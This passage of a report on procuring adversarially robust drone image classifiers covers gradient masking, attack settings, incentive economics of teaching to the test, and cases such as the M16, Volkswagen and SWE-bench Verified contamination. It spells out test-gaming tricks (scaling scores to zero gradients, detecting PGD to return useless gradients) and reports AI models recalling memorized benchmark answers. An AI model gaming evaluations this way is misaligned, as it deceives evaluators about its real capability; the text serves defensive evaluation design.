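The FGSM formula contains the correct label $y$, which gives a model another way to beat the attack. A simple classifier might compute a weighted sum of the pixels, $w\cdot x$, and answer "truck" if the sum is positive. To attack a picture of a truck, FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. To attack any other picture, it does the reverse. FGSM therefore adds the same faint pattern to every truck and the negative of that pattern to every other picture.

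A more flexible network trained on such images can learn to get the label from the pattern, which engineers call label leaking. The sign of it is higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones, because only the attacked images contain the hint. The 86.7% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured under FGSM is slightly above the 85.18% that Wong and colleagues measured on unaltered images with a similar network. These figures come from separate training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

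A tester can remove the hint by computing the attack from the model's own prediction on the unaltered image instead of the correct label, so that the pattern contains no information beyond that prediction. The PGD formula in the drone clause also uses the correct label, but its random starts and 20 steps make the pattern much harder to decode.

### When there is no gradient to follow

Adding steps doesn't help an attack that has no gradient to follow. Under the L2 norm, the Madry network's threshold filters leave PGD with no gradient to show which black pixels to push past 0.3. In this situation, called gradient masking, harmful changes exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead to them. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same term for what happens to FGSM in a catastrophic collapse.

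Some attacks don't use gradients. The Boundary Attack, for example, needs only the model's answers. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it toward the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. Schott and colleagues ran it alongside gradient attacks on the Madry network and on the network that rounds pixels to black or white, with an L2 budget of 1.5.

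| L2 attack | Madry network | Rounding network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 96% | 50% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 88% | 11% |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 90% | 5% |
| Boundary Attack | 37% | 84% |
| Most damaging of all L2 attacks, per image | 35% | 3% |

If a clause named the gradient attack and set a 60% pass mark, the Madry network would pass and the rounding network would fail. If it named the Boundary Attack, the reverse would happen, though neither network should pass. Schott and colleagues note that no attack worked best on every model they tested. The Madry laboratory had reported a typical L2 distance of more than 5 to the nearest harmful change, but they found one at 1.4 using the Boundary Attack.

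The Madry network had never been trained against L2 attacks, so training against them might remove the masking. Tramèr and Boneh compared three digit classifiers on 1,000 test images with an L2 budget of 2.

| Trained against | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | Most damaging L2 attack, per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| L∞, L1 and L2 | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

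An acceptance test that used L2 PGD would rank the first network above the second, although the first is nearly defenseless and the second is robust. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the second network would have reached a lower training loss by learning the same threshold filters as the first. Its training instead settled on a solution that was worse by the training objective but happened to hold up against other attacks. A contractor who optimized harder against L2 PGD might have lost that robustness.

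The third network was trained against a gradient attack for each of the three norms. It kept 70% to 76% accuracy against individual gradient attacks, but only 52% when the attacker could use any attack in any norm, including attacks that don't use gradients. Until then, researchers had generally believed that training against a strong gradient attack such as PGD would not produce gradient masking.

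### Settings a contractor can fit

A contract clause that names PGD as the attack still leaves several settings to choose, and the contractor can fit the model to any setting the contract fixes.

- Steps: Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network with 10 steps of PGD and then with 1,000. Accuracy fell only from 52.64% to 51.22%. For a network that reads photographed house numbers, it fell from 59.50% to 52.78%.
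- Step size: Large steps can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, which is how FGSM fails on a collapsed network.
- Restarts: Starting again from another random point gives the attack another chance. On one of their ImageNet networks, Wong and colleagues measured 43.46% with one start and 43.43% with ten, so restarts don't always matter.
- Loss function: The attacker chooses which number to push up, and a model can make one choice useless while remaining open to another.

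A contractor can easily make PGD fail by multiplying all of a classifier's raw label scores by 100. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring label, so its answers don't change, but a correct label that led by 5 points now leads by 500. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, then shrinks to roughly $e^{-500}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, and the sign of zero is zero, so it never leaves its random starting point.

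In effect, the test then adds only random noise to most of the images, which does little harm. The undefended digit reader in the study by Schott and colleagues still scored 96% under random noise. An undefended model could therefore pass the drone clause with one added line of code. Ordinary training also widens the gaps between scores, so a milder version of the problem can arise unintentionally. A loss that directly compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels avoids the problem, because multiplying the scores doesn't change the direction of its gradient.

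Tramèr and Boneh accidentally trained a network that overfitted to one setting of an attack. Their L1 attack changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step, and the setting controls how many. When they kept it constant during training, the network didn't become robust in general. Drawing it at random for every attack fixed the problem. They mention this only in a footnote and give no numbers. A buyer could still use the idea by stating a range for each setting in the contract and drawing the values at random on the day of the test.

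### Would naming AutoAttack close the gap?

A buyer could also name a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the model's scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and uses no gradients. The model gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

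Dong and colleagues compared AutoAttack with simpler attacks at the drone clause's budget of 8/255. They trained networks with 10-step PGD and kept the version of each that scored best under 10-step PGD on the test images, much as a contractor preparing for a known test might. The table shows three of their networks for reading house numbers. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the model's answers on the original and altered images. The last network is also trained to keep its answers close to a running average of its earlier ones, which discourages overconfidence.

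| House-number reader | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 54.51% | 52.22% | 46.61% |
| TRADES | 59.50% | 52.78% | 40.36% |
| TRADES with averaging | 59.81% | 58.24% | 51.45% |

With a pass mark of 55% under 10-step PGD, the buyer would reject the first network and accept the second, which is weaker under AutoAttack. The second and third networks are almost tied under 10-step PGD but 11 points apart under AutoAttack. Naming AutoAttack would improve the clause, but the buyer would have to lower the pass mark, since even the best of these networks barely exceeds 50% under AutoAttack.

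Naming AutoAttack as the test wouldn't close the gap, because its score is still only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Anyone can download the package, so a contractor can run it on every candidate model and submit the one with the highest score. Training against AutoAttack directly would be very slow, but the digit classifier that Tramèr and Boneh trained against three attacks shows that a model can learn to mask its gradients from several attacks at once. Square Attack might expose this masking because it doesn't use gradients, but the other three of AutoAttack's four parts do. AutoAttack scores also normally refer to a single perturbation budget, and Scionis and colleagues showed in 2026 that changing the budget can change how published defenses rank.

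The figures from Dong and colleagues date from 2021, and both models and attacks have changed since. A buyer should compare current models' accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack before setting a pass mark.

The contract should also require a separate score for each of the four attacks, so that the buyer can compare them. An attack that uses the model's weights should usually fool the model more often than one that uses only its outputs, because it has more information. If Square Attack fools the model on more images than the two versions of PGD do, the model is probably masking its gradients, and its PGD score is weak evidence of robustness.

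## Why contractors train to the test, and what disclosure does to the incentive

Fitting a model to a named attack usually costs a contractor less than making the model robust in general. The buyer sees the test score but can't directly see how robust the model is. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the buyer) pays an agent (the contractor) for work the principal can only partly observe.

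### Paying for one task when two matter

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, and more on the basic skills in the exam. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also shifts their effort toward the tasks that earn it.

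They prove a version of this for a contractor who remodels homes. The contractor spends $t_1$ hours on things nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and $t_2$ hours on something measurable, such as finishing on time. The pay is $\alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is the measured performance, $\alpha$ is the bonus rate and $\beta$ is a fixed sum. An hour on either task takes the same effort, and the contractor will work a certain number of hours without any bonus. The job is worthless to the homeowner if $t_1$ is zero.

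With no bonus, the contractor doesn't care how those hours are split, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split and get it. Any positive bonus rewards only hours spent on the measured task, so $t_1$, the time spent on the other task, falls to zero. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodeling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

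For the drone classifier, the measured task is resisting 20-step PGD and the unmeasured task is resisting all other attacks. Taken literally, the result implies that the buyer should drop the pass mark, pay a fixed sum and ask for general robustness. Few buyers could accept that, because they would have no evidence of robustness and would depend on the contractor's goodwill.

The result also relies on the two tasks competing completely for the contractor's time. In a more general version of the model, when the test measures effort without error, the best bonus rate is

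$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the buyer's gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task changes the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$, which is positive, is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder. The buyer should reward the test less if the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive) and more if work on one makes the other easier ($C_{12}$ is negative).

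Adversarial training against one kind of attack can make a model more or less robust to other kinds. The Madry network, trained against L∞ noise, did better than the undefended digit classifier under L2 attacks and worse under L0 attacks. So a buyer can't decide how much to pay for a robustness score without knowing which other attacks matter.

### A one-in-five threshold

A small model with invented figures shows how the contractor's choice depends on the chance of getting caught. Fitting the model to the test costs $1 million and general hardening costs $5 million. If someone exposes the fitted product's weakness after delivery, the contractor loses $20 million in repairs, refunds and future contracts. With $p$ as the chance of exposure, fitting is cheaper on average when

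$$1 + 20p < 5, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < 0.2$$

In general the threshold is the extra cost of hardening divided by the loss from exposure.

The calculation assumes that both versions pass the test, that nobody exposes a hardened product, and that the loss comes right away. It also assumes that the contractor knows $p$, cares only about average cost and has no third option. Changing some of these assumptions moves the threshold.

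| Change to the model | Fitting pays if the chance of exposure is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20% |
| Broad training lowers the test score, adding a 10% risk of losing a $10 million profit | 25% |
| A hardened product still has a 10% chance of exposure | 30% |
| Exposure comes ten years later, and the contractor discounts at 5% a year | 33% |
| The contractor can lose at most $4 million | 100% |

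All of these changes favor fitting to the test. But a contractor that worries about the soldiers who will use the product, or that couldn't survive a $20 million loss, would choose hardening even if the chance of exposure were somewhat lower.

The chance of exposure, $p$, may well be small. An enemy has to use an attack outside the test, someone has to recognize that an attack caused the failure rather than bad weather or operator error, and investigators have to trace the failure to the way the contractor trained the model. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, $p$ is 12.5%. The buyer can raise $p$ by testing with attacks that the contractor doesn't know, or raise the contractor's loss from exposure through penalties and warranties.

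### How honest engineers end up in the same place

Nobody at the company has to do this calculation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems in training, and their mathematics fits an engineering team just as well. Suppose quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the buyer, and the evaluation rewards it at rate $r_i$ if it covers that quality at all. The team behaves as if each quality had the weight

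$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the test covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test, rather than the buyer's real goals, drives the team's behavior. Wang and Huang require only that the team's behavior fit this pattern, whatever the team intends.

Suppose resistance to the named attack and resistance to other attacks are equally valuable, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $r_1$ all set to 1. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the best split is half and half. A team with λ of 0.5 puts 80% of its effort into the named attack, and a team with λ of 0.9 puts in 99%. Even a conscientious team with λ of 0.1 puts in 55%, so caring about the buyer's goals reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The model assumes that total effort is fixed. With more total effort, resistance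 to other attacks could end up higher than before.

The test influences engineers' routine decisions. They train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, as Dong and colleagues did with 10-step PGD. They also choose training data with the test in mind. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes AI developers selecting training examples that closely resemble the test's examples, which has effects similar to memorization. A team working on drone images would probably describe this as matching the training data to the customer's conditions, and that description might be accurate.

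### What the highest bidder score selects

The buyer's choice among bidders can also introduce overfitting, even if no bidder tried to fit the test. Suppose ten companies train models without knowing the test. Each model's score is the sum of its general robustness and an accidental fit to the attack used in the test, which depends on details such as the step size used in training. The two parts are independent and normally distributed across companies, each with a standard deviation of 5 points.

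On average, the best of the ten scores 10.9 points above the average bidder, and only half of that lead is general robustness. If the accidental fit varies twice as much as robustness, the top score is 17.2 points above average, and only 3.4 of those points are robustness. The buyer still does better by taking the top scorer than by choosing at random, but gets less robustness than the score suggests. With only two or three bidders, the top scorer can easily be the weaker model, as with two of the models for reading house numbers that Dong and colleagues tested.

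A company can run the same selection privately before it submits anything. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta published only the strongest result. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

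The number of tests affects how hard it is for a contractor to train to them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures a leaderboard's resistance to gaming by how many of its datasets a developer must train on to take first place. When a contract clause names only one attack, the contractor has to train against only that attack.

If the buyer picks the cheapest product that passes, price competition adds to the problem, because the contract goes to the company most confident that it won't be exposed. In the model above, a company that hardens its product must charge at least $5 million, while a company that fits its product to the test needs only $4 million if it expects a 15% chance of exposure, or $2 million if it expects a 5% chance.

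### When announcing the test gets more work done

Keeping the test secret can reduce effort. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares high-stakes exams with speed limits. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police stay hidden, drivers slow down everywhere when there are many police, but may speed on every road when there are few.

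The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and the buyer can test for two. The contractor loses $3 million for each tested kind that defeats the model. If the buyer draws the two at random and in secret, each of the ten kinds has a 20% chance of being tested, so leaving the model open to one kind costs the contractor an average of $0.6 million.

| Cost of defending against one kind | Kinds defended if the buyer announces the two | Kinds defended if the buyer keeps them secret |
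| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 million | 2 | 10 |
| $1 million | 2 | 0 |
| $4 million | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the test secret gets the most work from a contractor that can defend cheaply. When defense is expensive, announcing the test at least gets the contractor to defend against two kinds of attack. Lazear concludes that testers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

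Robustness against several kinds of attack still takes extra computation and reduces accuracy, so a buyer who tests only a few kinds may gain nothing by keeping them secret. The buyer can fix this by testing more kinds. With four secret kinds out of ten, the average cost of leaving a kind undefended rises to $1.2 million, and the contractor in the second row defends against all ten. Digital attacks are inexpensive to run, which gives a robustness tester an advantage over the police. If the buyer can run all ten, it can announce all ten, and secrecy then matters only for attacks not on the list.

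### Random weights and random tests

A buyer can also disclose which parts of a test might count but not how much weight each will carry. Jeremy Bentham proposed something similar for civil service exams in 1830, because candidates who don't know which part of the subject the examiner will choose have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes the idea with a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in which the agent knows which of two tasks is easier and the principal doesn't.

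Suppose a contractor has ten engineers to divide between defending against faint noise and defending against stickers. If the buyer pays $200,000 for the improvement each engineer makes on either, the contractor earns $2 million however it divides them. If noise is even slightly cheaper to defend against, the contractor assigns all ten to noise. Now suppose the buyer will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which kind of improvement earns $300,000 per engineer and which earns $100,000. Assigning all ten to noise earns the contractor either $3 million or $1 million, while an even split earns $2 million for certain. A contractor that dislikes risk moves toward the even split.

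The contractor wants higher pay for bearing that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than any opaque one if the agent has no private knowledge about the tasks, if the agent is too tolerant of risk to work on both, or if the principal doesn't need balanced effort. They also find cases where the coin toss does better, for example when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the measurements contain little random error.

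Opacity can still motivate a large defense company to prepare for more than one attack, even though a company with hundreds of contracts is probably tolerant of risk. That tolerance might weaken the case for opacity if pay were proportional to performance, as the model assumes, but the drone clause is pass or fail. If the buyer will draw one of two attacks, a contractor that prepared for only one has a 50% chance of losing the whole contract. With $10 million in profit at stake, covering the second attack is worth $5 million even to a company that is indifferent to risk.

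Braverman and Garg (2020) show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that randomness also reduces wasted effort. In their example, applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth and doesn't make the applicant any better. A published cutoff of 52 accepts exactly the qualified applicants, because someone at 50 will pay for two points and someone at 49 gains nothing by paying for three. But applicants at 50 and 51 have to spend money to be accepted, even though they were already qualified.

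The tester could instead accept applicants who score 49 with a probability of one third, those who score 50 with a probability of two thirds, and everyone who scores 51 or higher. Each extra point then adds at most a third to the chance of acceptance, so no applicant benefits from putting in the effort to gain one. The tester makes some mistakes, but if there is one applicant at each score, the total loss from those mistakes is smaller than the effort wasted under the fixed cutoff.

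The tester has to commit to the lottery in advance. Once nobody inflates their score, the tester can do better by ignoring the lottery and accepting everyone at 50 or above, and applicants who expect this will start inflating again. Similarly, once contractors have hardened their models against a wide range of attacks, a defense buyer would be tempted to run only the quick, familiar one because it would seem good enough. The contract should therefore require the buyer to make the random draw and run whatever comes up.

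### The contractor's case for a known test

Contractors have good reasons to want the test in writing. One is that an unknown test raises the price they have to charge. If hardening costs $5 million and an unknown test leaves a 25% chance of failing and earning nothing, the contractor has to charge about $6.7 million to break even on average. The buyer pays the extra $1.7 million, and some companies would not bid at all.

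A fixed private test can also be unfair to new bidders, because companies that have taken it before know more about it. Truong and colleagues discuss research on hidden scoring rules which suggests that developers could pool their results to work out what such a test contains, leaving outsiders at a disadvantage. Random tests can be unfair in a different way. If the buyer draws a new attack for each bidder, two companies with the same model could get different verdicts, and Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants. The buyer can avoid this particular unfairness by drawing the attacks once and using them on every product.

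A known test also shows engineers what the buyer values. A buyer who worries mostly about stickers but doesn't say so may receive a model hardened at great expense against faint noise. Secrecy can backfire this way whenever the tester doesn't know what the developers believe the test contains. Publishing the threat model mostly solves this, because the contractor can prepare for stickers without knowing which sticker attack the buyer will run. Not knowing the exact attack still makes the contractor's work harder, and the buyer has to decide whether broader robustness is worth it.

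### A secret test is not a secret defense

Security engineers distrust anything that works only while it stays secret. The rule goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. By that standard, a secret robustness test sounds like security by obscurity.

The rule applies to the defense, so a buyer can follow it fully and still keep the test private. The delivered model should hold up against an enemy who has its weights and knows how the contractor trained it, so the tester should have the same access and knowledge. The test attacks aren't part of the product, so leaking them after acceptance doesn't make the model less robust, though the buyer will need new attacks for the next product. If they leak before acceptance, the score becomes much less meaningful.

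Gradient masking is much closer to what Kerckhoffs warned against, because it protects a model only against attackers who rely on gradients. A secret test can expose this reliance on obscurity if it includes attacks that don't use gradients. Publishing the test also helps the enemy, because an attacker who reads that the buyer tested only faint noise up to 8/255 knows to try a sticker instead.

### Private content, public design

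Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, which meets many of these objections. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They acknowledge that some critics would publish everything and keep adding new tests, while others would hide nearly everything because large models can memorize so much.

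They would also hide the scoring thresholds, but that doesn't suit a contract because a bidder can't price a pass mark it doesn't know. The following division might work for the drone classifier.

| Part of the test | What the buyer discloses | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | All of it | Engineers know which dangers matter |
| Attack algorithms and settings | Broad families only | The contractor can't train against one exact attack |
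| Budget | A range | Robustness has to hold across the range |
| Test images | A few samples | The contractor sees the conditions but not the test |
| Pass mark | All of it | Bidders can set a price |

The buyer could finalize the undisclosed parts of the test before bidding starts and leave a sealed copy with a third party. A losing bidder could then confirm that nobody had changed the test to favor a competitor.

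Keeping test questions private takes work, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can record every question sent to it. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly. A buyer that runs the drone classifier on its own computers avoids this leak, but contractors commonly test products in their own laboratories. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a technical remedy, a sealed computing environment that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from Google. For a robustness test, the attack program would also have to run inside that environment, because PGD computes gradients from the weights.

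Whoever holds the secret test content also needs to be trustworthy. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models with private tests. Truong and colleagues warn that its clients' training data may resemble those tests. The same conflict of interest would arise if the company that wrote a defense buyer's test attacks also advised bidders on how to withstand them.

The public half of the proposal is harder to fulfill for robustness than for the SAT. The SAT's publisher can check whether high scorers go on to get good grades in college, but a buyer of drone classifiers has few records of enemies attacking models that passed the test. Physical trials are the nearest substitute, and in RAND's trial the printed patches did far less harm than the digital ones. A buyer who publishes the design of a digital test should include whatever field evidence exists that its scores predict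 performance on a real drone, and say so if there is none.

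## Products that passed the specified test and failed outside it

There is no publicly documented case of a defense contractor fitting an AI model to a robustness test. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because documenting a case would require someone to attack an accepted model in a way its test didn't cover and publish the result, and armed forces rarely publish the weaknesses of equipment they are using. Methods for checking are also immature. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that AI systems already in military service lack effective evaluation techniques, and describes a $3.9 million contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for tools to assess them. It is also possible that few contracts have yet included a robustness test specific enough for a vendor to fit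 a model to it.

The closest military example is an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When it used data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time rather than the supposed 90%. Nobody had attacked the program, and there is no sign that anyone had gamed a test.

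Fuller records exist for a rifle, diesel cars and a test of coding models.

### A rifle tested with ammunition it seldom fired

In the 1960s the US Army bought the XM16E1, an early version of the M16 rifle, from Colt. The specification limited each rifle's cyclic rate, the number of rounds it fires per minute while the shooter holds the trigger, to 850. Rifles that cycle too fast malfunction more often.

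The rifle's cyclic rate depends partly on the gunpowder. The original cartridges used DuPont's IMR powder. DuPont then said it couldn't meet the specification for pressure and velocity, so the Army looked for alternatives. In the spring of 1964, the Army tested and approved Olin Mathieson's ball powder, but the tests didn't measure the cyclic rate. That March, Colt's representative told the committee coordinating the rifle program that ball powder pushed the rate above the limit.

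The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) agreed with two key findings from a House subcommittee's 1967 investigation of the M16. The first was that Colt had warned the Army that more than half of its rifles would fail the cyclic-rate test if it had to use both IMR and ball powder, and the Army let Colt test with IMR alone. The second was that ball powder filled about 89 million of the 99 million rounds that troops used in Vietnam up to September 1966. The acceptance test therefore covered only about a tenth of the ammunition in use.

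Army trials in 1965 and 1966 measured cyclic rates close to 960 rounds per minute and found more malfunctions with ball powder than with IMR. Time magazine called the powder the root of the trouble and reported that the Defense Department had ordered changes to all the services' rifles, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. The Army panel agreed that ball powder was the major contributor to the total number of malfunctions, but it blamed the most serious kind, in which the spent cartridge sticks in the chamber, on poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. Many rifles would have failed an acceptance test with both powders, but such a test wouldn't have prevented every jam.

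As a repair, Colt redesigned the buffer, a part that absorbs the recoil of the moving parts, and this slowed the rate of fire. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) then found that rifles with the new buffer were less reliable with IMR powder than with ball powder. This reversed the earlier ranking of the two powders, although DuPont had also changed its formula in the meantime. Adversarial training can similarly trade one weakness for another.

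Changing the powder would not have made the M16 test representative. The Army had run about 250 tests of various kinds on the rifle, but only two in the tropics, the only place where troops had used it in combat.

| Source of the figures | Average rounds fired per malfunction |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance firing | 1,922 |
| Endurance test | 3,040 |
| Troop training | 2,293 |
| Trial in Panama | 296 |
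| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 |

Rifles malfunctioned about six and a half times as often in Panama as in acceptance firing. The reassuring figure from Southeast Asia is accurate only if soldiers in a war reported every malfunction, an assumption Bruno and colleagues call questionable. Buyers of AI models should be equally cautious when few complaints come from the field.

They also found that the rifle specification had no definite rule for rejection, so Colt could keep resubmitting rifles that had failed. If the drone clause had the same gap, a vendor could keep retesting a model whose true robust accuracy is 59% until it reached the 60% pass mark. The model's chance of passing at least once would be 19% with one attempt and about 65% with five, each on fresh images.

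Both Colt and the Army knew that the XM16E1 rifle's test was unrepresentative. Colt had told the Army about the problem, but the project manager blamed poor quality control of the rifles, and the Army badly wanted rifles for Vietnam. The panel agreed that officials had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test, but it rejected the subcommittee's charge that the officials' failure to correct the ammunition bordered on criminal negligence. A buyer of drone classifiers could easily end up in the same position if the contractor warns that a sticker defeats the model, but the buyer takes delivery anyway because the contract only covers PGD and the unit is waiting for its drones.

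### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen concealed the difference between how its diesel cars performed in the emissions test and outside it. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet the emission limits. In about 2006, Volkswagen engineers working on a new diesel engine realized that it couldn't satisfy both customers and stricter American limits. They wrote software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

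The laboratory test runs a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers. The software had a "dyno mode" for the rollers and a "street mode" for everything else. According to DieselNet, a website about diesel engines, engineers came to suspect that dyno mode was straining the exhaust system and causing hardware failures. In 2014 they changed the software so that the car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only after detecting a test. They also made detection more reliable by having the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn on rollers.

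EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, cars with the 2.0-liter engine emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, and those with the 3.0-liter engine at up to nine times. These are maximums, so the typical excess was smaller.

A different test led to the discovery. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analyzed emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use, and the results raised questions. Regulators then uncovered the software, and EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, about six years after the earliest affected model year. A week later, EPA announced that it would screen for such software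 in future.

Volkswagen cheated deliberately. According to the Department of Justice, it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing the cars with false statements about their emissions.

A contractor could cheat on the drone clause's test in a similar way. The 20-step PGD attack computes 20 gradients on nearly identical versions of one picture, which never happens on a drone in flight. A few lines of code could detect that pattern and return useless gradients. Rerunning the test on the delivered product wouldn't expose this code, just as another run on the rollers wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's. An attack that uses only the model's outputs would be more likely to expose it.

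Diesel cars without illegal software also tended to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, and in Europe they often exceeded the legal limit several times over. The older European test followed a fixed, rather gentle pattern of speeds, so manufacturers knew exactly which conditions to tune their engines for, and the rules left them some room to reduce pollution controls under other conditions. Much of this was lawful optimization, though regulators and manufacturers have disagreed about where the legal boundary lay. A contractor who reads 8/255 in a solicitation and trains at 8/255 is closer to these manufacturers than to Volkswagen with its illegal software. The European Union eventually added a test on public roads.

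### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to compare coding models since August 2024. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write its own repair that passes a set of tests it isn't given.

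OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified problem set and later abandoned it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that all the leading models the company examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns about each problem. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini could reproduce details of both the description and the repair from only a problem's identification number.

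One problem shows how this raises a score. The hidden tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. A programmer who knew only the description would have had little reason to add it. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later release of the software.

The tests were faulty as well. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required one specific implementation, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, its score couldn't exceed 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months,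 which left little room for honest progress. The real ceiling is uncertain because some flawed problems may still be solvable and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also marks the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI found that models with prior exposure were more likely to succeed, but it didn't say by how much, and nobody has established how many points models gained from that exposure.

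There is no evidence that the developers set out to memorize the test. The test problems came from public code that many of them use for training, and OpenAI found the contamination in its own models first. An honest drone contractor could have the same problem if the buyer took its 2,000 test images from a public collection of aerial photographs. The contractor might unknowingly have started from a model that another company had trained on those photographs. Military evaluators of radar target recognition have tried to avoid this by withholding test data from developers. For the drone classifier, new images would remove the advantage of memorizing pictures, but the contractor could still gain an advantage by training the classifier to defeat PGD.

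### Fake fingers made of something new

Fingerprint readers, like military systems, face adversaries who try to defeat them. An impostor can press a fake finger onto the sensor, so many readers include a spoof detector, a model that distinguishes living skin from imitations. Developers train it on images of real fingers and of fakes made from known materials such as gelatin, silicone and latex. Researchers have repeatedly found that detectors miss more fakes when the material was absent from their training. The increase varies a lot with the sensor and the material, since some new materials look much like old ones. Face recognition has a similar problem with new kinds of masks and screens.

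An average score can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector catches 98% of fakes made from each of four materials and 60% of fakes made from a fifth. If the acceptance test includes only the first four, the detector scores 98%. If the buyer adds the fifth and counts all five equally, it still scores 90.4%. An impostor who learns about the weakness will use only the fifth material and get past the detector 40% of the time.

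### What changes when someone looks for the weakness

Impostors choose their materials to avoid detection, whereas nobody chose the ammunition in Vietnam to make American rifles jam. For a robustness test, this difference matters more than whether the supplier was honest.

| Case | Kind of failure | What takes the product outside the test | Does an opponent look for the weakness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
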